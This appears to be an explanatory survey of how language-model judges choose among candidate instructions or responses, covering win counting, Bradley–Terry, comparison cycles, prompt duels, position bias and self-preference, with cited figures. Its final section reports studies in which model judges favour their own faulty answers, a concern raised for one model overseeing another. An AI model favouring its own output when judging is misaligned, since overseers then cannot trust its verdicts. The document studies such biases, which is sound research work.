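**Counting wins.** The simplest way to pick a winner from a round robin is to keep the candidate with the most wins, counting a tie as half a win. This is the same as a Borda count, which gives a candidate one point for every rival ranked below it. If several judges each rank four candidates, each first place earns 3 points, each second place 2 and each third place 1.

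Borda counts reward broad support. Suppose two judges rank candidate W first and two rank it last, while all four rank X second. W gets 6 points and X gets 8, so X wins although no judge ranked it first. This is useful when judges differ in taste but risky when one of them has found a real fault. If three judges rank the power-socket request first and the fourth ranks it last for mentioning price, it still gets 9 points, and a rival can at most tie with it.

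**Estimating strengths.** The Bradley–Terry model gives each candidate a strength s and assumes that

P(i beats j) = 1 / (1 + e^(sⱼ − sᵢ)).

A program finds the strengths that make the observed verdicts most probable. In a complete round robin, Bradley–Terry gives the same order as counting wins, as does Davidson's model of ties, so with four candidates it adds nothing to the choice of a winner. It helps when candidates have met different opponents, because beating a strong rival then counts for more than beating a weak one.

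Zhou and colleagues used it to choose between programs. For each contest problem, Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote 20 programs and compared each with four others chosen at random, which took 40 comparisons instead of the 190 needed to compare every pair. A small penalty in the calculation kept an unbeaten program's estimated strength from growing without limit. The table shows how often the chosen program was correct before the method rewrote any of them. The last column gives the gain over a random choice as a share of the gain from a perfect choice.

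| Problems | Random choice | Judge's choice | Perfect choice | Recovery |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 192 | 61% | 72% | 83% | 50% |
| 75 of medium difficulty | 76% | 95% | 100% | 79% |
| 64 hard ones | 11% | 23% | 50% | 31% |

The judge was least useful on the hard problems, where a good choice mattered most. If this result for programs also holds for instructions, recovery will be lowest on the inputs with the most demanding constraints.

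**Choosing the most informative pairs.** A Swiss-system tournament, as in chess, pairs candidates with similar results so far. Singh and colleagues first make sure every candidate has met a minimum number of opponents. They then sort the candidates by current score and compare neighbours that haven't met yet, since comparing a clear leader with a clear loser adds little information. With 16 candidates, they use 16 to 48 comparisons, while a round robin needs 120.

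Their judge also rates both candidates from 1 to 10 in each comparison, and clear wins count for more. Each comparison's weight is the difference between the two ratings divided by 9, with a small minimum, and a candidate's score is its weighted share of wins. If a candidate wins one comparison 9 to 3 and loses another 6 to 7, the comparisons have weights of 0.67 and 0.11, so its score is 0.86, although it won only half its comparisons.

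### Cycles

Pairwise verdicts don't always fit into a ranking. A judge may prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A, which gives each candidate one win. In a knockout between these three, the candidate that sits out the first comparison always wins, so the draw decides the result without the builder knowing.

A judge's preferences can form a cycle even when every verdict is correct. Suppose the judge has three requirements and prefers whichever candidate does better on two of them. If the candidates rank A-B-C on the first requirement, B-C-A on the second and C-A-B on the third, then A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. *Can LLMs Rank?* (2026) traces the study of majority preferences to the 18th-century mathematician Condorcet. Putting the requirements in a strict order of priority, as the prompt for the train requests does, removes this source of cycles.

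*Diagnosing LLM Judge Reliability* (2026) defines the usual measure for each document as the number of cycles divided by the number of possible groups of three candidates. Four candidates form four such groups. If every verdict were a coin toss, 25% of groups would be expected to contain a cycle, because two of the eight possible outcomes for three candidates are cycles.

Real judges vary widely in how often their verdicts form a cycle. *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Xu, Ruis and colleagues, 2025) compared responses from three models at a time. GPT-4 Turbo's verdicts formed a cycle on 4.0% of instructions when the three models differed clearly in ability, and on 8.5% when they were similar. For GPT-3.5 Turbo, the rate was 21% to 23%, close to the coin-toss rate. The order of the responses caused some of these cycles, but not all. For long answers to questions, *LFQA-HP-1M*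 (2026) found cycle rates of 4.7% for GPT-4o, 12.2% for Llama 4 and 15.3% for Gemini 2.5.

*JEV versus LLMs* (2026) reports the lowest rate of cycles. A judge called JEV compared 80 political-science responses with one another, and 639 of the 82,160 groups of three (0.8%) were cycles. However, the 80 responses probably include many large differences in quality, while four drafts written for the same input are likely to be closer in quality.

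At the other extreme, *ELSPR* (Yu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports 68% for Qwen2.5-Max, but it uses a different measure, the share of responses in any inconsistent group. It also treats a verdict that changes with the order of the responses as a tie. Under its definition, a judge is inconsistent if it prefers A to B but calls a tie between B and C and between C and A. Those verdicts can be reasonable, because C may lie between A and B, with its difference from each too small for the judge to detect. *TrustJudge* (2025) also counts some patterns with ties, such as A beating B and B beating C while A and C tie. A builder comparing published rates has to check how each paper defines inconsistency first.

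A cycle affects the choice of winner only if it involves first place. If one candidate beats the other three, a cycle among those three is harmless. Cycles at the top are more common when candidates are close in quality, and in that case a wrong choice makes little difference. A builder who runs a round robin can treat such a cycle as a tie after checking that all the candidates in it meet the essential constraints.

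### A vote on instructions

*RECAST* is a rare case where the model judges ranked instructions. Human experts chose the same winner as the models' Borda count in 94.6% of cases, but they judged only clarity and fluency, so their agreement is not evidence that the winners kept all their constraints.

Guo and colleagues used a broader test for the responses in the same dataset. The experts' criteria included accuracy and whether the response followed the instruction, and agreement was 95.7%. An equivalent test for the instructions would have checked every rewrite against its list of constraints.

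Agreement on the winner also doesn't measure the gain. If the four rewrites were almost equally good, even a perfect choice would have improved the dataset very little, because σ in the formula would be close to zero. If one model usually wrote the best version, the builder could have used that model alone and saved most of the cost of rewriting. To measure the gain, the builder would need quality scores for all four rewrites, or a comparison between models trained on the chosen rewrites and models trained on rewrites picked at random.

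### Duels between prompts

A judge that reads two instructions has to predict how well each will work. When an assistant will use a prompt repeatedly, the builder can instead run both candidates and have the judge compare the results. *LLM Prompt Duel Optimizer* (Wu, Verma and colleagues, 2025) builds a method on this idea. In each duel, a model answers the same question under two prompts, and a judge picks the better answer without an answer key.

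One duel is weak evidence, so the method repeats it with many questions. If prompt A's answers win 32 of 50 duels against prompt B's, A's estimated chance of beating B is 64%. The method looks for a Condorcet winner, a prompt that beats each of the others more than half the time. If there is none because of cycles, it chooses the Copeland winner, the prompt that beats the most opponents.

To save calls, the method concentrates on the duels that could still change the result. It represents the chance that prompt i beats prompt j by a probability distribution,

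Beta(wins of i + 1, wins of j + 1),

which is wide after a few duels and narrows as results come in. In each round, it draws random values from these distributions to pick a prompt that could plausibly be the best, and then an opponent that might still beat it. Prompts that lose repeatedly soon stop appearing. From time to time, a model writes a variation on the current leader, and the new prompt joins the contest.

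Among five methods that used no answer key, this one found the most accurate prompt on 13 of 16 reasoning tasks. Most of its leads were under three percentage points, less than the typical variation between runs. A few were large, such as 94.2% against 86.1% on a task about working out who is lying.

The quality of the judge limited the results. In one test with 20 prompts, a perfect judge would have found the best prompt by the fourth round. With Llama 3.3 70B as the judge, the leading prompt on the task about liars was typically the second or third best. On a geometry task, the leading prompt stayed between sixth and eighth best, because the judge was barely better than chance at recognising the right answer. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was a much more accurate judge on that task and led to better prompts. *Duel-Evolve* (2026) describes a similar search that uses only a model's preferences between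 pairs and can also work on prompts.

Duels suit a standing prompt for a travel assistant, because both versions serve the same travellers and the purpose is to get better answers. They don't suit the train requests, which are test items. An easy request would tend to win its duels, although a harder one might be a better test. Like the response-based filters, duels don't check whether a request meets its constraints.

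## Position bias: when the order of the candidates decides

A judge has a position bias if it favours a candidate because of its position in the prompt. For example, such a judge may choose the window-seat request over the power-socket request when the window-seat request comes first, but choose the power-socket request when the two are swapped. A knockout or a round robin repeats this kind of comparison many times, so the bias can affect every step of the selection.

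### Two measures that can disagree

Researchers measure position bias in two ways, both of which require judging each pair in both orders. The *net preference* is how far the share of verdicts favoring the candidate shown first is from one half. The *flip rate* is the share of pairs whose verdict changes when the two candidates swap places. *A Survey on LLM-as-a-Judge* (2024) calls much the same properties preference fairness and position consistency.

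Leaving ties aside, let F be the share of pairs on which the judge picks the first place in both orders, and S the share on which it picks the second place in both. Then

flip rate = F + S,  
net preference for the first place = (F − S) / 2.

Pairs with a consistent winner don't affect the net preference, because the winner appears first in one order and second in the other. Suppose a judge changes its verdict on 20 of 100 pairs when the order is swapped. If it always picks the candidate shown first in those 20 pairs, the first position wins 60% of all verdicts, a net preference of 10 points. If it always picks the first candidate in ten of them and the second in the other ten, the net preference is zero, but the order still decides the winner in a fifth of the pairs.

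Real judges differ in this way. In *Pair Difficulty Matters*, Brocai and Becker (2026) had six small models compare school texts in both orders. GPT-5.4-mini flipped on 20% of the pairs and GPT-5.4-nano on 22%, but 97% of GPT-5.4-mini's flips favored the first text, compared with only 61% of GPT-5.4-nano's. By the formulas above, their net preferences are about 9 and 2 points.

A flip rate also includes verdicts that change from run to run without any swap. To check for this, Shaik, Villuri and Doboli (2026, *Will the Judge Flip?*) gave four small open models 100 comparisons twice in the same order. No verdict changed, whereas swapping the responses changed between 19 and 47 verdicts, depending on the model.

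A judge that ignores the order can still reverse its verdict by chance when the candidates are swapped. If it picks a given candidate with probability p each time, its two verdicts differ with probability 2p(1 − p), which is never more than 50%. In *Who Judges Matters* (Awuni, Achenie and colleagues, 2026), judges from four open-weight model families reversed 55.4% of their verdicts, so the order must have influenced them.

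### A fixed bonus for one place

A simple model shows which pairs are likely to flip. Let d be the quality of the first candidate minus that of the second, as the judge perceives it, and suppose that standing first adds a fixed bonus b. The judge picks the first candidate whenever

d + b > 0.

Swapping the candidates turns d into −d but leaves b unchanged, so the winner changes whenever the difference is smaller than b in either direction. If the differences follow a bell curve centred on zero with standard deviation s,

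flip rate = 2Φ(b/s) − 1,

where Φ(x) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below x. With b at 0.2 standard deviations, 16% of pairs flip. If the candidates become more alike, so that s halves, the same bonus amounts to 0.4 standard deviations and 31% flip. With identical candidates, the first place always wins.

Near-identical candidates are therefore the worst case, and a builder who draws several drafts from one model tends to produce them. If two candidates' qualities have correlation ρ and each varies with standard deviation σ, the spread of their difference is

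s = σ × √(2(1 − ρ)).

For pairs of candidates with ρ = 0.9, s is about a third of its value for unrelated pairs, so a judge that flips on 16% of unrelated pairs would flip on 47% of these.

These flips do little harm if the candidates are close. In this model, a bonus of 0.2 standard deviations loses only 2% of the gain from a perfect choice between two candidates. The loss rises to 8% when the flip rate is 31% and to 18% when it is 47%.

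But the judge's choice depends on the difference it detects between the candidates, which may be much smaller than the real one. A judge that misses the word "cheapest" treats two requests for a train as equally acceptable, even though one breaks an essential constraint. Their order can then decide whether that request enters the test set.

### Whether close pairs really flip more

Brocai and Becker's experiment is a good test of the model because people had rated every text, and their ratings give an independent measure of how far apart two texts are. The experiment used 200 school texts that teachers had compared for ease of reading and 200 student essays graded from 1 to 6. The table shows flip rates for the school texts, in the quarter of pairs with the smallest gap in human ratings and the quarter with the largest. The last two columns show how often the text shown first won when a verdict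 flipped.

| Judge | Flips, closest quarter | Flips, furthest quarter | First place wins flips, school texts | First place wins flips, essays |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-nano | 28% | 10% | 61% | 21% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 34% | 4% | 97% | 3% |
| Ministral 3 3B | 30% | 8% | 89% | 2% |
| Ministral 3 14B | 27% | 3% | 89% | 2% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 91% | 54% | 100% | 100% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 43% | 4% | 99% | 86% |

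Every judge flipped more often on close pairs, as the model predicts, but the flips were less concentrated there than expected. GPT-5.4-mini flipped on 20% of all pairs. If it rated the gaps as the teachers did, all its flips would be among the closest 20% of pairs, so it would flip on 80% of the closest quarter and none of the furthest. It actually flipped on 34% of the closest quarter and 4% of the furthest. Evidently, it rates some pairs as close that people rate as far apart, and vice versa.

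The last two columns show that a judge's b can change with the kind of text. Four of the six judges mostly favoured the first place on school texts and the second place on essays. A builder therefore can't assume that a bonus measured on one kind of text holds for another.

Shi, Ma and colleagues (2025), in a second paper called *Judging the Judges*, tested 15 judges in over 150,000 evaluations of responses. They too found that the gap in quality between two responses strongly affects position bias, while the difference in length doesn't. The evidence for the worst case therefore comes from judges comparing responses or human-written texts, not instructions.

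Brocai and Becker conclude that a judge that often flips can still rank texts reasonably well. Gemma 3 4B flipped on 78% of the school texts, but a ranking built from its verdicts in both orders had a correlation of 0.68 with the human ranking, close to GPT-5.4-nano's 0.69. Its few consistent verdicts on distant pairs were enough to put the texts roughly in order. Across the 12 combinations of judge and collection, the accuracy of the ranking correlated strongly with consistency on distant pairs (0.90) and only weakly with consistency on close ones (0.25).

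That reassurance applies less to a builder who picks one of four drafts, because four drafts for the same input may contain no distant pairs, while a collection of 200 school texts contains many. Brocai and Becker expect close pairs to matter more as tasks get harder and judges improve.

### The early findings

Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023) were among the first to report position bias in language-model judges. In *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*, they swapped the order of the two responses in each pair and found that most of their judges favoured the response shown first.

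Wang, Li and colleagues (2023) showed in *Large Language Models are not Fair Evaluators* how much the order can distort a result. They compared Vicuna-13B, a small open model, with ChatGPT on 80 questions, using ChatGPT and GPT-4 as judges. The prompt told both judges not to let the order affect their judgment. With ChatGPT as the judge, Vicuna won 2.5% of the comparisons when its response came first and 82.5% when it came second. GPT-4 favored the first response instead, and Vicuna won 51.3% when it came first and 23.8% when it came second.

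The same experiment gave an early sign that order matters most when the two responses are close in quality. GPT-4 gave conflicting verdicts on 46.3% of the questions when comparing Vicuna with ChatGPT, but on only 5.0% when comparing Vicuna with Alpaca-13B, a clearly weaker model. Its verdicts were fairly stable when its scores for the two responses differed by at least three points on a ten-point scale.

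Later work confirmed the pattern with more judges. Shi and colleagues' first results, released in 2024, covered 12 judges and added a measure of how stable a verdict is when the same comparison is repeated. By then it was clear that the size and direction of the bias varied from judge to judge.

Small models still often flip their verdict when the order of the answers changes. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* swapped the order within 1,120 pairs of answers and found inconsistent verdicts on 76.2% of them for Llama 3 8B, 44.4% for Qwen3 4B and 25.3% for Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) compared eight judges on pairs in which one response follows its instruction and the other doesn't. The flip rate fell from 32.0% for Qwen3 1.7B to between 11.7% and 14.7% for models from MiniMax. More accurate judges flipped less often (a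 correlation of −0.96), but this doesn't show that accuracy itself reduces the bias.

### Twenty-one judges in 2026

The widest comparison is *Reliability without Validity*, for which Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026) collected about 541,000 judgements from 21 models made by nine companies in March and April 2026. They measured net preference on MT-Bench, a set of 2,391 comparisons between chatbot responses. For most of the judges, they also measured flip rates on both MT-Bench and JudgeBench, a set of 350 harder pairs in which one response is objectively correct. They ran each comparison three to five times with the randomness setting at zero to measure repeatability.

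Net preference ranged from 0.002 for Gemini 2.5 Pro to 0.192 for Qwen 3 8B. The median flip rate was 0.09 on MT-Bench and 0.17 on JudgeBench. The table shows eight of the judges. Its repeatability score, measured on MT-Bench, is 1 when repeated runs agree perfectly.

| Judge | Net preference, MT-Bench | Flip rate, MT-Bench | Flip rate, JudgeBench | Repeatability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.004 | 0.038 | 0.022 | 0.958 |
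| Kimi K2.5 | 0.004 | 0.095 | 0.121 | 0.917 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.038 | 0.035 | 0.020 | 0.977 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.047 | 0.127 | 0.380 | 0.959 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.057 | 0.077 | 0.253 | 0.954 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.083 | 0.114 | 0.105 | 0.932 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.125 | 0.122 | 0.219 | 0.988 |
| Qwen 3 8B | 0.192 | 0.189 | 0.367 | 0.992 |

The harder pairs roughly tripled the flip rates of GPT-4o mini and Llama 3.3 70B, but Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro flipped less on them than on the easier pairs. A pair is close only for a judge that can't tell the responses apart, and Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro were the best at identifying the correct JudgeBench response.

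The two most repeatable judges, Qwen 3 8B and Gemini 2.5 Flash, also had the two largest net preferences for one position. A judge can be both repeatable and biased, since one that always answered A would repeat itself perfectly. A builder who gets the same answer from five runs of a comparison in the same order has therefore learned nothing about position bias.

The table's net preferences and flip rates can't be on the same scale. Without ties, the net preference can't exceed half the flip rate, but Qwen 3 8B has a net preference of 0.192 and a flip rate of 0.189. Ties may be the reason. If a tie counts as the first place not winning, a judge that calls a tie on 20% of pairs and divides the rest evenly has a net preference of 0.1, even though it favours neither place. The net preference also doesn't show which place a judge favours.

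Like the judge in the earlier example, Kimi K2.5 has almost no net preference and a flip rate near 10%. Most of its flips may be due to instability unrelated to order. Across three identical runs, 4.3% of its verdicts differed from its own majority verdict, which implies that two such runs disagree on about 9% of pairs.

Norman and colleagues turned off or minimized the newer models' built-in reasoning so that all the judges worked under similar conditions. Their results may therefore overstate the bias of reasoning models in normal use. Singh's results for Claude Sonnet 4.5 showed that reasoning doesn't remove all flips. Still, in an October 2026 test, swapping the candidates changed at most 6 of 100 verdicts beyond chance for judges released that year, compared with 37 and 21 for two older judges.

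### The same judge on another task

Claude Haiku 4.5 appears to have little position bias in Norman and colleagues' results, with a net preference of 0.041. In *BayesJudge*, Zhang, Meng and colleagues (2026) gave it 1,000 pairs of news summaries in both orders. It chose the second summary both times on 794 pairs and the first summary both times on one. On Norman and colleagues' measure, that is a bias of at least 0.40, about ten times what they found.

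Zhang and colleagues fitted a version of the bonus model to these verdicts. For two equally good summaries, the estimates imply that the odds of choosing the one shown second are about 110 to 1 for Claude Haiku 4.5, 3 to 1 for GPT-4o mini and 1.25 to 1 for DeepSeek-V4-Flash.

At least three things could explain the difference. Summaries of one article resemble each other more than chatbot responses do, so the perceived differences are probably smaller. The prompt allowed only a single-letter answer, while Norman and colleagues' judges wrote some reasoning with their verdicts. The task may also change the bonus, as it did with school texts and essays. Neither experiment varied one of these factors while holding the others fixed.

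GPT-4o mini's preference for one position can change direction. When it judged pairs of summaries in both orders, it chose whichever summary came second both times in 273 pairs, and whichever came first both times in 27. In *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), it chose the response shown first in most of its verdicts on 21 of 29 questions.

Two rewrites of the same instruction are probably more like two summaries of one article than two chatbots' responses. The summary result is therefore the more relevant warning for a builder who wants a single-letter verdict.

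### Why the order matters to the model

The causes of position bias inside a model are still uncertain. A language model processes the prompt from left to right, so it can use the first candidate when processing the second, but not the second when processing the first. This asymmetry doesn't explain why some judges favour the first position and others the second.

A second explanation is that models tend to choose by position from any list of options. *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?* (Xu, Hirasawa and colleagues, 2026) found position bias even in judges that scored one text at a time and so had no candidates to compare. The study varied only the order in which the prompt listed the five possible scores. Each score appeared in each position equally often, so an unbiased judge would choose every position 20% of the time. When scoring summaries, GPT-OSS-20B chose the first option 27.8% of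 the time and the last 16.8%, while Gemma 3 27B chose the first 11.5% of the time and the last 31.4%.

Training data may also cause position bias. Norman and colleagues point out that the usual way of loading RewardBench, a collection of response pairs, always puts the preferred response first. A model trained on data laid out this way could get every answer right by always choosing the first response. Order also affects people, as *JudgeLM* (2023) notes, so models trained on human verdicts may pick up some of that bias.

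Mukherjee and Sitaram recently examined the internal pathways that carry position bias. Shaik and colleagues, who cite that work, tested the narrower question of whether a model's internal state predicts a flip. They recorded a judge's internal activations, the numbers that pass between its layers, just before it gave its verdict in one order. They then used a simple statistical classifier to predict from these numbers whether the verdict would change after a swap. For Qwen3 8B, the classifier assigned a higher risk to a pair that flipped than to one that didn't 85% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. For the other three judges, the figure was between 62% and 76%.

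The classifier did better than one that used the judge's stated confidence, the probabilities of its answers, the lengths of the responses and the choice itself. It also worked on MT-Bench without further training. The judge's internal state therefore contains some sign, before it answers, that the verdict may flip, but that sign need not cause the flip.

### What random order fixes

The simplest remedy is to tell the model not to let the order matter, but Wang and colleagues' results show that this can have little effect. The next simplest is to choose the order at random for each pair, which needs no extra calls.

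Suppose two equally good generators, X and Y, each write one candidate for 10,000 inputs. The judge gives the candidate shown first a bonus of 0.2 standard deviations and makes no other errors. The table shows the results that the bonus model predicts.

| Procedure | Calls | Wins for X | Inputs where the worse candidate wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| X always first | 10,000 | 5,790 | 790 |
| Random order | 10,000 | 5,000 | 790 |
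| Both orders, coin toss if they conflict | 20,000 | 5,000 | 790 |
| Both orders, combining the strength of preference | 20,000 | 5,000 | 0 |

Randomizing the order removes X's unfair advantage, but the worse candidate still wins just as often. These errors now favor X half the time and Y the other half, so they cancel out over many inputs. That is enough for a builder who wants to know which generator is better. It doesn't make the choice on any single input more reliable, because the builder keeps only one candidate and errors on other inputs can't correct that choice.

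Shaik and colleagues' data show the same limit in practice. Their judges' verdicts matched the correct answer 60% to 69% of the time on pairs that didn't flip, but only 47% to 51% of the time, about chance, on pairs that did. Choosing the order at random leaves accuracy on the flipped pairs at 50%.

Random order still prevents a serious error, in which position bias favours the same candidate for every input. A program that runs a round robin often compares candidate 1 with 2, 3 and 4, then 2 with 3 and 4, and finally 3 with 4, always showing the lower number first. Candidate 1 is then shown first in all three of its comparisons and candidate 4 in none. If the four drafts are nearly identical and the judge favours the first place, candidate 1 wins for every input, and the builder has paid for three drafts that could not win.

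### Running both orders

Running each pair twice doubles the number of calls, so a fair test has to hold the budget constant. Wang and colleagues did this by sampling six judgements for each of the 80 questions, either all in one order or three in each, and averaging the scores. GPT-4's agreement with people was 60.9% with one order and 62.5% with both, at a cost of $6.38 either way. ChatGPT's was 55.6% and 58.7%, at $0.34. These gains amount to one question for GPT-4 and two or three for ChatGPT, so they are only weak evidence, but they suggest that a builder who plans to repeat a judgement anyway should swap the candidates between repeats.

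Wang and colleagues also had people judge the 20% of questions on which the six verdicts disagreed most. Agreement with the human verdicts rose to 73.8% for GPT-4 and 71.3% for ChatGPT, close to the 71.7% that a single human annotator averaged. Part of that gain is automatic, because the same annotators judged those questions and supplied the verdicts that counted as correct. The total cost was $23.10 with GPT-4 and $18.30 with ChatGPT, compared with $30 for having a person judge every question.

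Treating every conflict as a tie prevents the bonus from deciding any pair, but it leaves the closest pairs without a winner.

### Combining the strength of preference

The method in the last row of the earlier table does better because it uses how strongly the judge prefers a candidate, not just which one it picks. In the bonus model, the window-seat request has an advantage of d + b when it comes first and d − b when it comes second. Adding the two cancels the bonus and leaves 2d.

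*Bayesian Calibration of Win Rate Estimation with LLM Evaluators* (2024) describes the simplest version, in which the judge scores both texts in each order and the text with the higher total wins. If the window-seat request gets 8 against 6 when it comes first and 6 against 7 when it comes second, it wins by 14 to 13, even though the two verdicts conflict.

With access to the judge's probabilities, a builder can separate preference from bias more precisely. Zhang and colleagues work with log-odds, the logarithm of one probability divided by the other. Let ℓ₁ be the log-odds in favour of a candidate when it comes first and ℓ₂ when it comes second. Then

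preference = (ℓ₁ + ℓ₂) / 2,  
bias towards the first place = (ℓ₁ − ℓ₂) / 2.

If the judge gives the window-seat request a 90% chance of being better when it is listed first and 30% when it is listed second, the log-odds are 2.20 and −0.85. The preference is their average, 0.67, which corresponds to a 66% chance that the request is better, and the bias is half their difference, 1.52. A builder who tried only the first order would see 90% and couldn't tell how much of it was due to quality.

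Averaging over both orders works only if the judge's probabilities are informative. A judge that has just written a paragraph in favour of one candidate may give it a probability near 100%. If the judge favours a different candidate in each order, each candidate averages about 50%, and the result doesn't favour either. *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* found that leaving out the written reasoning reduced the most extreme disagreements between the two orders, but sometimes increased the average disagreement. Since reasoning often makes verdicts more accurate, a builder has to test whether that gain outweighs the extreme disagreements for their judge.

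It's also possible to estimate the bias once and subtract it everywhere, without running every pair twice. *DIAL* (2026) traces this idea to work from the 1970s that added order effects to the Bradley–Terry model. If candidates i and j have strengths sᵢ and sⱼ, and i comes first,

P(i beats j) = 1 / (1 + e^−(sᵢ − sⱼ + b)).

A program can estimate b along with the strengths if the order varies enough across the comparisons. The method assumes that b is the same for every pair. This assumption is unsafe across different tasks, as the results for school texts, essays and summaries show, but it is more reasonable within one batch of similar instructions.

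### Training, prediction and scoring

Developers who can train their own judge can show it every training pair in both orders, with the correct winner marked each time, so that position no longer predicts the winner. Training costs far more than a second call and requires access to the model's weights. It also doesn't guarantee an unbiased judge. *JudgeLM* describes a judge that was trained specifically to compare answers and still favoured the first one.

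Shaik and colleagues' classifier could save calls to the judge by limiting the second order to pairs whose verdict is likely to flip, though they didn't measure how many. The classifier also needs access to the judge's activations, which companies don't provide for closed models.

Scoring candidates one at a time removes the effect of their order, but other order effects remain. When Xu and colleagues changed only the order of the score options, the highest-scoring response changed on 15% to 41% of prompts. The order in which a prompt listed several criteria also affected the scores. Averaging over several random orders of the options helped the most biased judges, and about three orders gave two thirds of the improvement that ten gave. Balancing the orders exactly was hardly better than choosing them at random.

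Checking each candidate separately against the essential constraints at least keeps the place of the other candidate from affecting the answer.

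## Self-preference: when the judge favours its own text

Running a comparison in both orders can reveal position bias but not self-preference. A judge that favours one position in the prompt will choose a different text when the order is swapped. If the judge wrote the power-socket request and favours it for that reason, it will choose that request in both orders, and the builder will see two matching verdicts.

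The bias is also hard to measure, because a model that usually picks its own text may simply write better than its rivals. Suppose models X and Y each write a train request for many inputs, and X is the judge. On 1,000 of those inputs, exactly one of the two requests obeys the ban on price:

| Request that obeys the ban | Inputs | X picks its own | X picks Y's |
|---|---|---|---|
| X's | 800 | 760 | 40 |
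| Y's | 200 | 100 | 100 |

X picks its own request on 860 inputs. This preference is *justified* on 760 of them, because X's request is the better one, and *harmful* on the other 100.

How biased X looks depends on the measure. X picks its own request on 86% of inputs, and 88% of those choices are justified. When its own request is the worse one, X still picks it half the time. A perfect judge would pick X's request on 800 of the 1,000 inputs, so X picks its own only 6 percentage points too often. That net figure is small because X's errors partly cancel. It wrongly picks its own request on 100 inputs (10 points) and wrongly rejects it on 40 (4 points).

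Even the 100 harmful choices don't prove self-preference, because X may miss hidden mentions of price in anyone's text. To separate the two explanations, a researcher has to compare how X treats its own faulty requests with how it treats equally faulty requests that it didn't write. The early studies lacked that comparison.

### Recognition or familiarity

In *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations*, Panickssery, Bowman and Feng (2024) had three models compare news summaries, including some the models had written, and tested whether each model could recognise its own. The better a model was at recognising its own summaries, the more it favoured them. This made self-preference look like a kind of self-awareness, which worried safety researchers because they often want one model to supervise another.

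Wataoka, Takahashi and Ri (2024) offered another explanation in *Self-Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge*. They found that judges give higher scores to text with low perplexity, whoever wrote it. A model's own text is usually predictable to that model, so a bias towards predictable text would look like self-preference even in a judge that couldn't recognise its own work.

Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026), in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, tested both explanations. Their judges checked outputs against one criterion at a time, answering yes or no. For code, each criterion was a test that the program had to pass, so the researchers knew the right answer. They divided the rate at which a judge wrongly passed its own failures by the rate at which it wrongly passed those of unrelated models. A ratio of 1 means no self-preference.

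On code, nine open-weight judges had a combined ratio of 1.88 for their own outputs that they recognised and 0.72 for those they didn't. This fits the recognition account but doesn't prove that recognition is the cause. When a program looks correct, a judge may be more likely both to claim it as its own and to pass it.

To test whether familiar wording explains self-preference, the researchers compared only the quarter of outputs that each judge found least surprising. If familiarity fully explained the preference, the ratio for these outputs should be 1. It was 1.48 for code, 1.03 for medical advice and 0.94 for simple constraints such as "no commas". Familiarity could therefore fully explain the result for simple constraints, but not for code.

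However, models may not have a general ability to recognise their own text. *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* (Żatuchin, 2026) cites two studies that found no consistent self-recognition across ten models.

### Questions with a known answer

One way to separate bias from quality is to use tasks with checkable answers. *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* (Chen, Wei and colleagues, 2025) had 11 models from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families judge their own answers against those of seven other models, ranging from Llama 3.2 1B to GPT-4o. The tasks were maths problems (MATH-500), multiple-choice questions on many subjects (MMLU) and short Python programs (MBPP+). Each judge saw every pair in both orders.

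Models that were better at a task chose their own answers more often, with correlations of 0.77 to 0.82, and judged more accurately. Most of their self-preference was justified. On maths problems that only one of the two models had solved, the largest Qwen and Llama judges were right in about 95% to 97% of the cases where they chose their own answer, compared with 81% to 89% on the other two tasks.

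The models judged much worse on questions they had got wrong. When Qwen2.5 72B had a wrong answer and its rival a right one, it chose its own 86% of the time on maths and 73% on MMLU. The overall share of justified choices was still high because the model was seldom wrong. Harmful self-preference was generally stronger in the more capable models, at least on maths and MMLU. Chen, Wei and colleagues interpret this as overconfidence and consider it a danger for anyone who relies on strong models to oversee others.

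The explanation may be more mundane. A model probably doesn't understand a problem it got wrong, so it would struggle to judge anyone's answer to it.

### Open-ended requests

Most instructions and most requests to chatbots have no answer key, so Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the Surface*, used a panel of three other models (GPT-4o mini, Gemini 1.5 Flash and DeepSeek-V3) as the reference. Their score is the share of comparisons in which a judge picks its own text minus the share in which the panel picks that text, like the net figure of 6 points in the example above.

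One result shows why a reference is necessary. Qwen2.5 72B awarded itself 52.3% of its comparisons with Llama 3.1 70B, but the panel awarded it 54.5%, so by the panel's standard Qwen underrated itself. Comparing Qwen's figure only with the 50.0% that Llama awarded it would suggest a slight bias in Qwen's favour.

The panel is a rough reference, though. On 100 pairs that people also judged, it matched their choice on 74 and overstated the stronger model's win rate by 3 points. A score of 2 or 3 points is therefore too small to mean much.

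The largest differences were between model sizes. Against Llama 3.1 70B, Qwen2.5 0.5B scored 41.7 points and Qwen2.5 14B only 2.1, so the researchers recommend larger judges. However, a very small model that guesses will pick its own response in about half of the comparisons. If its responses deserve to win only 8% of them, it will score 42 points without any preference for its own text. The high score of the small model therefore may not contradict the finding that stronger models are more biased when they err.

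### Replacing the judge's answer with an equally bad one

The missing comparison came with *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues, 2026). The test starts with a question on which the judge's answer is worse than a rival's. The researchers find a third model whose answer is also worse than that rival's, and they have the judge compare this substitute with the rival's answer. If s is the probability that the judge picks the inferior answer, averaged over both orders, then

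excess = s(judge's own inferior answer) − s(another model's inferior answer).

When several substitutes are available, the second term is their average. The researchers then average the excess over all such questions and test whether the result is above zero.

In the earlier example, X picked its own faulty request on 100 of 200 inputs (50%). Suppose it also picks a third model's faulty requests over Y's on 88 of those 200 (44%). Then only 6 of the 50 percentage points depend on whether X wrote the request.

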